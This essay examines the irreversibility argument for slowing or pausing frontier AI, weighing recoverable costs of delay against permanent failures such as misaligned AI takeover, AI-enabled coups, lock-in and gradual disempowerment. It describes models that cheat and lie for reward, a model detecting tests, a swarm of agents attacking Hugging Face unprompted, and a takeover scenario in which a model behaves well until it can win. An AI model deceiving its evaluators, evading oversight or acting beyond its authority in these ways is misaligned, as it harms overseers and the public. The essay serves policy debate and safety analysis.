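# The Irreversibility Argument for Slowing AI

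## The argument and the debate it answers

The irreversibility argument is a case for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that a society that slows AI unnecessarily loses some years of benefits but can make up most of them later, while one that moves too fast may lose something it can never get back. Nobody can yet tell whether slowing is necessary, so supporters of the argument conclude that it is better to risk slowing too much.

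The argument concerns the AI transition, the passage from today's AI to systems that exceed people at nearly all cognitive work and hold much practical power. One worry is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures, Christiano (2026), a co-inventor of a standard method for training language models, argued that current training yields models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He fears this could end in a takeover, in which AI systems control the Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Supporters also worry about lock-in, where some values, rulers or institutions become so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. Either could amount to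 an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the idea in much this way, counting a permanent dystopia alongside extinction.

### Slowdown, pacing and pause

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development, the work of building models more capable than those that exist. Rodriguez (2026), in an explainer for the careers and research group 80,000 Hours, points out that even if governments stopped companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today. The benefits of existing models therefore mostly don't count among the losses from delay.

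Pacing is a slowdown in which capabilities still advance, but only as fast as safety work and checks allow. Rodriguez describes two ways to do it. Under checkpoints, a company builds freely until a model reaches a dangerous level of some capability, such as hacking, and must then show that it can control the model before going further. Under a speed limit, governments cap the computing power a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap slowly. Checkpoints delay development only for as long as the safety problem takes to solve, but they depend on reliable safety tests, and OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. A cap on computing power does not depend on such tests, but it becomes less effective as researchers learn to get more out of the same chips.

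A pause is a slowdown in which frontier capability development stops for a time. One example appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, as Semafor's *View* describes it, the United States and China cooperate to halt frontier research for a couple of years while the industry builds safeguards. The line between pacing and a pause is blurry, because a company that fails a checkpoint in effect pauses until it passes.

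People who oppose slowing AI have four main arguments:

- Delay forgoes benefits, among them new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, which Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, cite as a reason not to take slowing lightly.
- Whoever holds back loses ground to rivals who do not, which is why, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported, AI's builders think that no single lab can afford to brake alone.
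- Advanced AI could protect people against other catastrophes, so a delay leaves them exposed for longer, an objection that Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recorded among those she had heard.
- Restraint can backfire, as Fist and Khan fear it will if frightened politicians reach for crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres.

Supporters of the irreversibility argument can grant that all of these costs are real. Their question is which of them last.

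### The four premises

1. Some failures of a fast AI transition are permanent.
2. The costs of delay are mostly recoverable.
3. Waiting brings knowledge or protection that makes a permanent failure less likely.
4. Waiting keeps the choice open, so that people who hold back now can still go ahead later.

Therefore, when people do not know whether to go fast or slow, delay is the better error.

The argument needs all four, and each can fail in its own way.

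| Claim | If it is false | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some failures are permanent | People could repair a bad transition, and speed might win on an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits | *What makes a loss irreversible*; *Why a bad AI transition might be permanent* |
| The costs of delay are mostly recoverable | Both mistakes do lasting harm, and the question becomes how large and how likely each harm is | *Which costs of delay can be made up later*; *Other catastrophes that could strike during a delay*; *Slowdowns that could become permanent* |
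| Waiting brings knowledge or protection | Society takes the same gamble later, at the same odds | *Whether waiting brings useful knowledge* |
| Waiting keeps the choice open | Someone else makes the choice in the meantime | *Whether waiting keeps the choice open when rivals continue* |
| Delay is therefore the better error | The premises could be true and speed still the wiser course | *Option value: the formal case for waiting*; *Choosing when both speed and delay can do permanent harm*; *What the argument establishes* |

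The argument concludes only that moving too slowly is a better mistake than moving too fast. It leaves open how long a delay should last and whether it should involve pacing or a pause. It also does not support giving up advanced AI for good. If AI could do for humanity what its enthusiasts expect, never building it might mean permanently losing most of what the future could have held, which would be an existential catastrophe by the definition above.

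### How advocates have put it

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, people who worried about extinction from AI had, in her experience, mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. She wanted to show that they had been hasty. Parts of the irreversibility argument appear throughout the essay. She argues that even a couple of extra years would be valuable because safety research would continue and because geopolitics and public opinion can change quickly. She thinks delay is "probably finite by default", and she found the fear that AI research would never restart so wild that she did not try to answer it.

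Grace also remarks that reaching a world of AI-made wonders a bit later is "fine for posterity", although for people alive today it could mean dying just short of it. This remark contains both the asymmetry and its most obvious exception. But Grace offers it as a motive people have for wanting AI soon. She implies the irreversibility argument, but never combines these points to argue that delay is the safer mistake.

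Hendrycks and colleagues stated the argument outright a year later, answering the question of whether AI's benefits might justify its risks with "extinction is forever". A new drug's side effects fall on the people who take it, whereas this risk is global, so they want AI developed slowly enough to bring existential risk down to a negligible level, for example under 0.001% per century. They also respond to accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, that even if humanity loses access to one more galaxy with each year of delay, it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct.

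The comparison is powerful because the two losses differ so much in size. If there are *N* reachable galaxies of equal value, a year's delay loses about 1/*N* of the total, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly 1/*N*. With billions of galaxies, almost any reduction would be enough. However, the calculation assumes that the delay lowers the risk at all (premise 2) and that nothing else irreversible happens during it (premise 3), and a large *N* doesn't establish either assumption.

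By 2025, proposals for international agreements were drawing on the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states it almost in full. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything.) Because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, the proposal favours conservative limits on AI "rather than risk overshooting catastrophic thresholds", and it treats even a 10% chance of extinction as reason enough to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for a global halt but concedes that one is not politically feasible at present, so it proposes building an "off switch" that would let governments halt later. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

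The "option" in the off-switch proposal is an option to stop, whereas premise 4 concerns an option to proceed. A government could have either without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both keep choices open. It might be free to build AI next year but have no means of halting it, or it might be able to impose a halt that it could never lift.

In July 2026, employees of the AI companies asked for the option to stop in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then quickly exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not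 exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the letter was a request to prepare, and that people could sign it without thinking the time to slow had come. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. Both are right, and I think the letter drew broad support partly because of its wording.

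Support was also thinner than one might assume from the headline number. A count by Andrew Trask, which Zvi reproduces, put the early signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. However, a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The statement only implies the asymmetry, since an option to buy time is worth having only if delay is sometimes less harmful than the failure it averts. It contains no claim that a failed transition would be permanent or that society could make up lost time. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, added the warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

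Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went from preparing to slow down to calling for it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, among them the AI company Hugging Face. He wants pacing and expressly not a halt to training, and he proposes three steps:

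- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

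The essay appeared on 12 September. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded with support. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense. He changed his mind partly because he believes researchers could now use the extra time well.

His case also leaves the asymmetry implicit. He argues that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. His most concrete example of harm is a swarm that takes over the internet within 6–12 months and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An economy could recover from that, and the harm would be permanent only if the damage kept growing with the power of the systems, as he expects it to.

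Other advocates in 2026 were blunter about permanence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the default course as a poorly controlled surge in AI capability that "either ends the world or dooms it to permanent techno-oligarchy". In his November lectures, Christiano called a takeover the end of human sovereignty and estimated the odds as roughly even if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could. He acknowledged that he had not based this estimate on a quantitative model. He thinks the world should probably slow down now. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready for more.

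These writers focus mostly on how bad a failed transition would be. They say much less about whether the losses from delay could be recovered, and opponents can challenge them most effectively on that point.

### The opposing case

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) made such an attack on 30 November 2026 in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy argues that AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and by an enormous rise in investment. That investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment, and investors are easily frightened. Momentum will be hard to restore once broken, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest decline. Only Moore's law would then drive progress. Wolajacy also holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than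 even a moderate existential risk.

wolajacy accepts the irreversibility argument's claim that people should fear the mistake they cannot undo, but thinks the pause is that mistake. If that is right, premise 2 fails because the largest loss from delay would be permanent, and premise 4 fails because those who waited could not simply go ahead later. The objection depends heavily on the winter being permanent. A winter that ended after twenty years would be a serious loss, above all to people who died during it, but for later generations it would still be a delay.

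## What makes a loss irreversible

An AI winter can be a delay for later generations but a permanent loss for people who die during it. Whether the losses from delay are recoverable therefore depends partly on what people mean by "irreversible", and that meaning varies.

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of an Alaskan oil project that starts five years late. The oil is still in the ground, but people who would have used it during those years went without it, and that can't be undone. Likewise, if AI is delayed, people who would have benefited from it during the delay go without. If this were enough to make a loss irreversible, both mistakes the irreversibility argument compares would be irreversible, and the contrast between them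 would disappear.

It is just as easy to define "irreversible" so that it applies to nothing. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that people could in principle undo almost any change, given enough time, energy and resources. They want a definition that avoids both extremes.

### Four senses of the word

People call a loss irreversible when they mean one of four things:

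- Physical impossibility: nobody can restore what was lost, whatever they spend.
- Prohibitive cost: people could restore it, but only at a price they cannot or will not pay.
- Compensable loss: a particular amount is gone for good, but later gains can make up for it, as with a month's missed wages.
- Loss of choice: people lose the ability to decide again, so that they are stuck with the result even if they come to regret it.

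A loss can fit more than one description. The irreversibility argument relies mostly on the contrast between compensable loss, which includes most losses from delay, and loss of choice, which would follow a failed AI transition.

A loss that is physically impossible to reverse justifies much caution only if it is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

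The difficulty of reversing a loss is a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and judges reversibility by how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. The obstacle need not be financial or physical. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun.

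Compensation is also different from substitution. Pols and Romijn borrow the example of a loaf of bread, which may compensate someone for losing a glass of water but will not quench their thirst. Sunstein (2018) observes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never know whether what they offer to repair a loss is enough.

One reason to be careful with the word "irreversible" is that it can imply a value judgement. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each sense, he identifies what kinds of things it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. For example, a physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible is only describing a process, while a doctor who calls an injury irreversible usually implies that the patient was better off before.

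In the debate about AI, calling a loss irreversible or recoverable nearly always involves a value judgment. Someone who calls a year of lost growth recoverable is claiming that income later is about as good as income now. Economic data can show whether income catches up, but not whether catching up compensates for the delay.

### Lost options and irreplaceable things

Sunstein thinks environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm have two different ideas in mind. One, from economics, concerns lost options. If people don't know how bad a loss will be and expect to learn more, it can be worth giving something up now to keep the ability to prevent it. This is option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. Sunstein thinks this idea fits climate change best.

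The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns irreplaceable things. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something unique and different in kind from money. Sunstein adds that this does not make tigers infinitely valuable. People regularly trade irreplaceable things against ordinary ones. Parents, for example, take some precautions to protect their children but not every possible one. He claims that people misunderstand such a loss if they count it as just another cost.

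Option value supports paying a premium for flexibility, and economists can try to calculate how large that premium should be, but irreplaceability, as Sunstein admits, does not imply any particular policy. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) presents both ideas for a wider range of fields, including public health and medicine.

Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, as a loss of options and as a loss of something irreplaceable. Lock-in is mainly a loss of options, because people might live comfortably under a permanent regime and still have no means of changing it. But irreplaceability also counts against slowing AI, because each person who dies while waiting for a cure is irreplaceable too, and a richer society in 2060 does not replace them. Supporters of the irreversibility argument who use irreplaceability to explain why extinction is terrible must therefore count these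 deaths as well, and claim that far more that is irreplaceable is at stake in extinction than in delay.

### The objection that everything is irreversible

In February 2024, a commenter, emre kaplan, argued in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running forum thread, that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, and that taking more time to learn and plan makes people less likely to be stuck with a poor outcome. Matthew Barnett, the thread's author, who favours faster AI development, replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that large changes just tend to be less reversible than small ones. The argument therefore seemed to him to reduce to the advice that people should generally delay large changes. He thought this rule would have held up the industrial revolution and a great deal of social and moral progress.

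A large change can be easier to undo than a small one, so the irreversibility argument need not be a general prejudice against change, as it would be if Barnett were right. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, proposes a better test than size, which is how much of an action's effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed course. Some effects fade by themselves, and people can reverse others. Doubling a tax is a larger change than publishing one secret file, but a government can halve the tax again the next year, while the clerk who published the file cannot make people forget it.

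Permanence alone is not quite enough to make a change worth fearing, because the effects of the industrial revolution have lasted and most people are glad of them. Advocates need a reason to fear some lasting changes more than others. A natural answer is that a change is worse the more later choices it removes. On this view, industrialisation was permanent but left people with more choices, whereas extinction would leave them with none.

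DeepMind researchers met a similar problem when they tried to stop AI agents from doing needless damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that receives a penalty whenever it can no longer return the world to some earlier state. Any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent has no more reason to avoid breaking a hundred vases than to avoid breaking one. Barnett's objection is similar, because if every action is simply irreversible, calling an action irreversible doesn't help anyone decide which actions to worry about.

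Their solution was to measure how much harder an action makes it to reach every possible state of the world. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be the reachability of state *s* from state *x*, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. If *b* is the baseline state, *c* is the current state and *n* is the number of possible states, the penalty is

(1/*n*) × the sum over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0).

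The measure penalizes large losses more than small ones, but not in proportion to how people value what is lost. Suppose that a room contains a hundred vases, and that its state is just the list of which ones are intact. Breaking one vase puts every state in which it is intact out of reach. Those are half of all possible states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives about 0.999, so breaking the remaining ninety adds almost nothing to the penalty. A better measure would require deciding how much each option is worth, as well as counting options. Krakovna and colleagues allow for this in a more general formula, which gives different outcomes different weights.

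The formula also counts only losses. Applied to the industrial revolution, it would include every way of life that industry ended but leave out the antibiotics it made possible. A fair test has to subtract the choices an action removes from those it opens up.

Another decision is what to compare the result with. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state becomes unreachable once the customer eats it. Penalising every departure from the present gives the agent a reason to prevent harmless changes that other people want, which is roughly what Barnett fears from advocates of delay. The agent stops interfering if the penalty instead compares the world with what would have happened had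 the agent done nothing.

Barnett's objection therefore defeats a crude version of the argument, but not a version based on which later choices an action removes, what they are worth, and what would have happened otherwise. This version is harder to defend because advocates can no longer rely on the size of the change AI will bring. A successful AI transition might pass the test as easily as industrialisation did, so they have to argue from the chance that the transition fails in a way that removes very valuable choices.

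Losing a choice is not always bad. Most people would be happy to lose the option of starting a nuclear war, for example. Sunstein points out that people sometimes deliberately give up flexibility, as when a country adopts a constitution that binds its future governments.

Another commenter in the thread, Michael_PJ, doubted that people at the time of the industrial revolution could have used the extra information that a delay would have brought, but thought that delay might have been right if they could have. The gamble paid off, but that does not show it was wise. This is fair, though it makes the case for delay depend on the separate premise that waiting teaches people something.

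### For whom, and over what period

Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a particular party, which can be one person, a village or the whole of humanity. A change is irreversible for that party if its effects will probably last for at least the party's lifetime, if the party cannot undo them or acquire the means to, and if they destroy something that the party has reason to think nothing can replace. The definition also covers the creation of something with no equivalent, such as nuclear waste.

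They apply the definition to Tanzania, whose government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The leases may not be irreversible for the country, which will still exist when they expire, but they are irreversible for the small farmers who worked the land.

The table applies the four senses to six losses. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

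| Loss | Physically impossible to undo? | Very costly to undo? | Can later gains compensate? | Does it remove the ability to choose again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of economic growth | The year itself is gone | Catching up takes faster growth later | Mostly, for people who live to see them | No |
| One person's death | Yes | No sum is enough | Not for the person; partly for dependants | For the person, yes; for society, no |
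| Stolen model weights | No, but the owner may never know that every copy is gone | Yes, because the owner must trace every copy | Often, as newer models overtake the stolen one | The owner can no longer control who runs the model |
| An extinct species | Yes, with present technology | No sum is enough at present | Another species may do the same job in the ecosystem, but it is not the same species | People lose the choice to keep it, and few others |
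| A dictatorship that lasts a century | No | Yes, for its subjects | Perhaps, for generations born after it falls | For people who die under it, yes; for later generations, no |
| Human extinction | Yes | Nobody is left to pay | Nobody is left to compensate | Yes, for everyone and for good |

Whether a loss is irreversible depends on the point of view, except for human extinction, which is irreversible from every human point of view. Even a year of lost growth can be judged in two ways. If an economy that normally grows by 2% a year stands still for one year, people reach each later level of income a year late. They soon recover compared with where they started, but they remain about 2% poorer than they would have been unless growth speeds up. Anyone who calls the loss recoverable should say which comparison they mean.

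The length of time considered matters just as much. In the 2024 exchange, kaplan argued that making utopia 2 percent more likely, where the alternative is mediocrity, is far more important than reaching it ten years sooner. If this means two percentage points, utopia would last *T* years of equal value, and the alternative is treated as worthless for simplicity, then waiting gives up ten good years for an expected gain of 0.02 × *T* years. It is worthwhile only if *T* is more than 500, or larger still if mediocrity is worth something. Waiting is therefore an easy choice for someone who thinks in millions of years, but someone who counts only the next fifty would give up ten years for an expected gain of one.

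Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) is closer to the second position. Barnett bases his case for speed largely on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. Many of them would die during a long delay, which would make it irreversible for them by Pols and Romijn's definition. How much weight their deaths should have is a separate question, but premise 2 is plausible only if "recoverable" means recoverable by humanity over generations.

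An advocate who judges delay from the standpoint of later generations has to judge a failed transition the same way. A dictatorship that collapses after a century then also counts as recoverable, however terrible it was for the people who lived under it. Krakovna and colleagues' measure gives the same result in its simplest form, which ignores how long a state takes to reach. If people could rebuild a free society just as it was after a hundred years of tyranny, the penalty would be zero. If reachability instead shrinks by 3% for each year of waiting, a free society a century away has a reachability of only about 0.05, but a twenty-year delay to AI is then penalized too, because it cuts the reachability of AI's benefits to about 0.54. Lock-in would belong with extinction rather than with delay only if it lasted far longer than a century or left the people who outlived it unable to rebuild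 what they had lost.

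## Why a bad AI transition might be permanent

Even very bad regimes have tended to end, because rulers die, soldiers refuse orders, rivals invade, or heirs want different things from their parents. The first premise of the irreversibility argument is that a fast AI transition could fail in ways that none of these would correct. Advocates describe three ways this could happen: misaligned AI takes control, a small group uses AI to seize power, or people gradually lose their influence without anyone deliberately taking it. In each case, people can correct the mistake only for a while, and they may lose the ability to do so well before the worst of the harm.

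### Takeover by misaligned AI

The best-known argument that humanity gets only one attempt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the time before an AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Developers do all their testing in the first period, but the AI has to behave well in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

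A takeover might go like this:

1. A company trains a model whose goals differ from the ones it intended. Researchers who notice can retrain the model or scrap it.
2. The model behaves well in tests, perhaps because it recognises them, and the company releases it. The company can still withdraw it, though customers who rely on it will suffer.
3. Copies of the model come to run so many computers, businesses and weapons that they would win if people tried to shut them down.
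4. The copies act against people.

At step 3, people lose the ability to correct the mistake, even though nothing alarming may have happened yet. An AI that planned a takeover would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so a long record of good behaviour would be only weak evidence of safety. Engineers usually make a technology safe by finding out why it failed, as they did when early aircraft crashed. After a successful takeover, nobody would be able to use what they learned from the failure.

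This argument is weaker if the systems people can safely study closely resemble the first one that could take over. If AI improves slowly, researchers will spend years with systems that are almost capable of takeover, and they may see clumsy attempts fail. There must still be a first system that could succeed, but it will differ less from the ones they have studied. For example, if researchers need eight months to understand a new model and capabilities double every four months, the newest model will be four times as capable as the last one they understood. If capabilities double every two years, it will be only about 1.3 times as capable.

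An AI takeover that killed everyone would be permanent for humanity. But William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes for the research group Forethought, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that even extinction might not leave this part of the universe permanently without civilisation. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50% and independent, there is a 25% chance that neither happens. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would then raise the chance of any civilisation here by only a quarter of a point.

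The possibility that another civilisation might replace humanity matters to someone who cares only whether some civilisation exists, but it doesn't reassure anyone who cares about humanity in particular or doubts that the replacement would be as good. The same question arises if AI outlives humanity and builds its own civilisation, though the value of an AI civilisation is a separate dispute.

### Seizure of power by a small group

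Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check on rulers by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry about AI workforces that obey one leader instead of the law, secret loyalties built into systems before others adopt them, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models.

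A bad transition is fairly easy to correct while a government is still automating its army. A legislature can insist that military AI refuse illegal orders, and human officers can object if the legislature doesn't. Even a successful coup need not be permanent, because the new rulers may still depend on workers who can strike and face foreign armies. A bad transition can no longer be corrected once the rulers don't need anyone who might refuse them and no outside power can remove them.

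*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how such a regime could then last. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can.) MacAskill summarises the method with the example of a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and gives that AGI authority over police and military robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

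His essay covers most of the things that have brought regimes down, and how technology might deal with each.

| What has ended or changed regimes | What could prevent it | What this would take |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Much longer lives, or an AI that closely imitates the ruler | Technology that does not exist yet |
| A new generation has different values | Rulers choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps of children | Precise control over what minds want |
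| Soldiers refuse orders or the public rebels | AI does the policing and fighting | Reliable AI in nearly every security job |
| A foreign power intervenes | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack | A decisive lead, or a lasting advantage for defenders |
| An invention, a disaster or a blunder upsets the regime | Better forecasting and, eventually, no major inventions left to make | Very advanced technology |

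Several of these methods work only if the rulers can make AI do what they want. A permanent dictatorship of this kind therefore requires them to solve the alignment problem, and failing to solve it would lead to a takeover by misaligned AI. Better techniques for controlling AI could make a takeover less likely but a lasting dictatorship more feasible. Rulers who tried to establish one before those techniques were good enough might lose control to the AI instead. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control.

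A regime would not need all of this technology on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone knows how to make a regime last forever. A temporary lead might be enough to start the process. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests that the first country to claim unowned resources in the solar system could gain up to a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

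Even if each period is twice as long as the last, however, a regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its risk of falling in each period also shrinks quickly. With a constant 10% risk per period, it has about a 48% chance of surviving the first seven periods, which total 1,270 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81%. MacAskill's example shows how a regime could outlast any in history, but permanence requires the stronger assumption that its rulers keep getting better at removing threats over ever longer periods.

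Nobody has built an institution like this, so the argument relies on predictions about what future technology would allow. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky chose lock-in as a weak point of his own case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He wrote that before *AGI and Lock-in* described a more detailed mechanism. MacAskill thinks some people would use such a mechanism, because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves. He cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe.

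MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely good and bad outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, leaving about two thirds in 2100. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He also allows that some lasting influence could be good, for example if the liberal values in the US Constitution shaped the institutions that follow AGI.

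### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

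Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. A firm that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, so most firms switch to AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, while people still do the tasks AI cannot, and then collapse before automation is complete. Companies increasingly sell to other companies and to AI systems, because those customers have the money to spend.

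The government's incentives change next. It once needed educated, cooperative citizens who paid taxes and served in the army, and it often gave them rights in return. If it can tax AI profits and automate its police, it has less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, whose governments already depend less on their people. Those states show how citizens' influence can weaken, but they don't show that the loss is permanent, because their governments still need human officials and soldiers.

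In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology may no longer need human followers to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another often moves the problem elsewhere. For instance, citizens could vote for the state to share out AI profits. Those living on the payments could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

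Parliament could reverse any single purchase, law or redundancy for as long as votes still decide what the state does. Citizens who had lost their formal influence could still strike or revolt, as they have in the past. Kulveit and colleagues' best reason for calling the loss "effectively irreversible" is that an automated security service could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone. Gradual disempowerment would then become permanent at much the same point as a coup would, when the state no longer needs people to keep order. Citizens might not notice how close they were to that point, because growth could be high and crime low.

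Other accounts leave more room for repair. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Much of the remedy is to manage how AI enters the economy and make sure people can still meet their needs. People could do both after the disruptions had begun.

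It is also unclear how much this kind of failure depends on the speed of AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A pause would interrupt that progress, and slower progress would give regulators and the public more time to adapt. But Kulveit and colleagues developed their argument to apply to incremental progress, and a firm has the same reason to replace its workers whether suitable AI arrives in five years or twenty-five. Someone could therefore agree that disempowerment would be permanent and still doubt that slowing AI would prevent it.

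### The case that society could recover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind much of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work to use those products. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can technically do.

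If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society would have many chances to correct a bad transition. Armies would automate over decades and see problems in early units before replacing the rest. Workers would lose bargaining power slowly enough to vote for protections while their votes still mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and repair it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They also warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

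Narayanan and Kapoor's case is a good reason to doubt that the transition will be sudden, but a weaker reason to dismiss permanent failure. They describe what they view as the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a 10% chance of something much worse, which is the kind of possibility the irreversibility argument is about. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

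Slow adoption also offers less protection against AI that acts without permission. A hospital can wait twenty years before letting AI prescribe drugs, but waiting will not stop someone else's AI from breaking into its computers. Resilience helps only if people still have enough power after a failure to repair the damage.

### What the attack on Hugging Face shows

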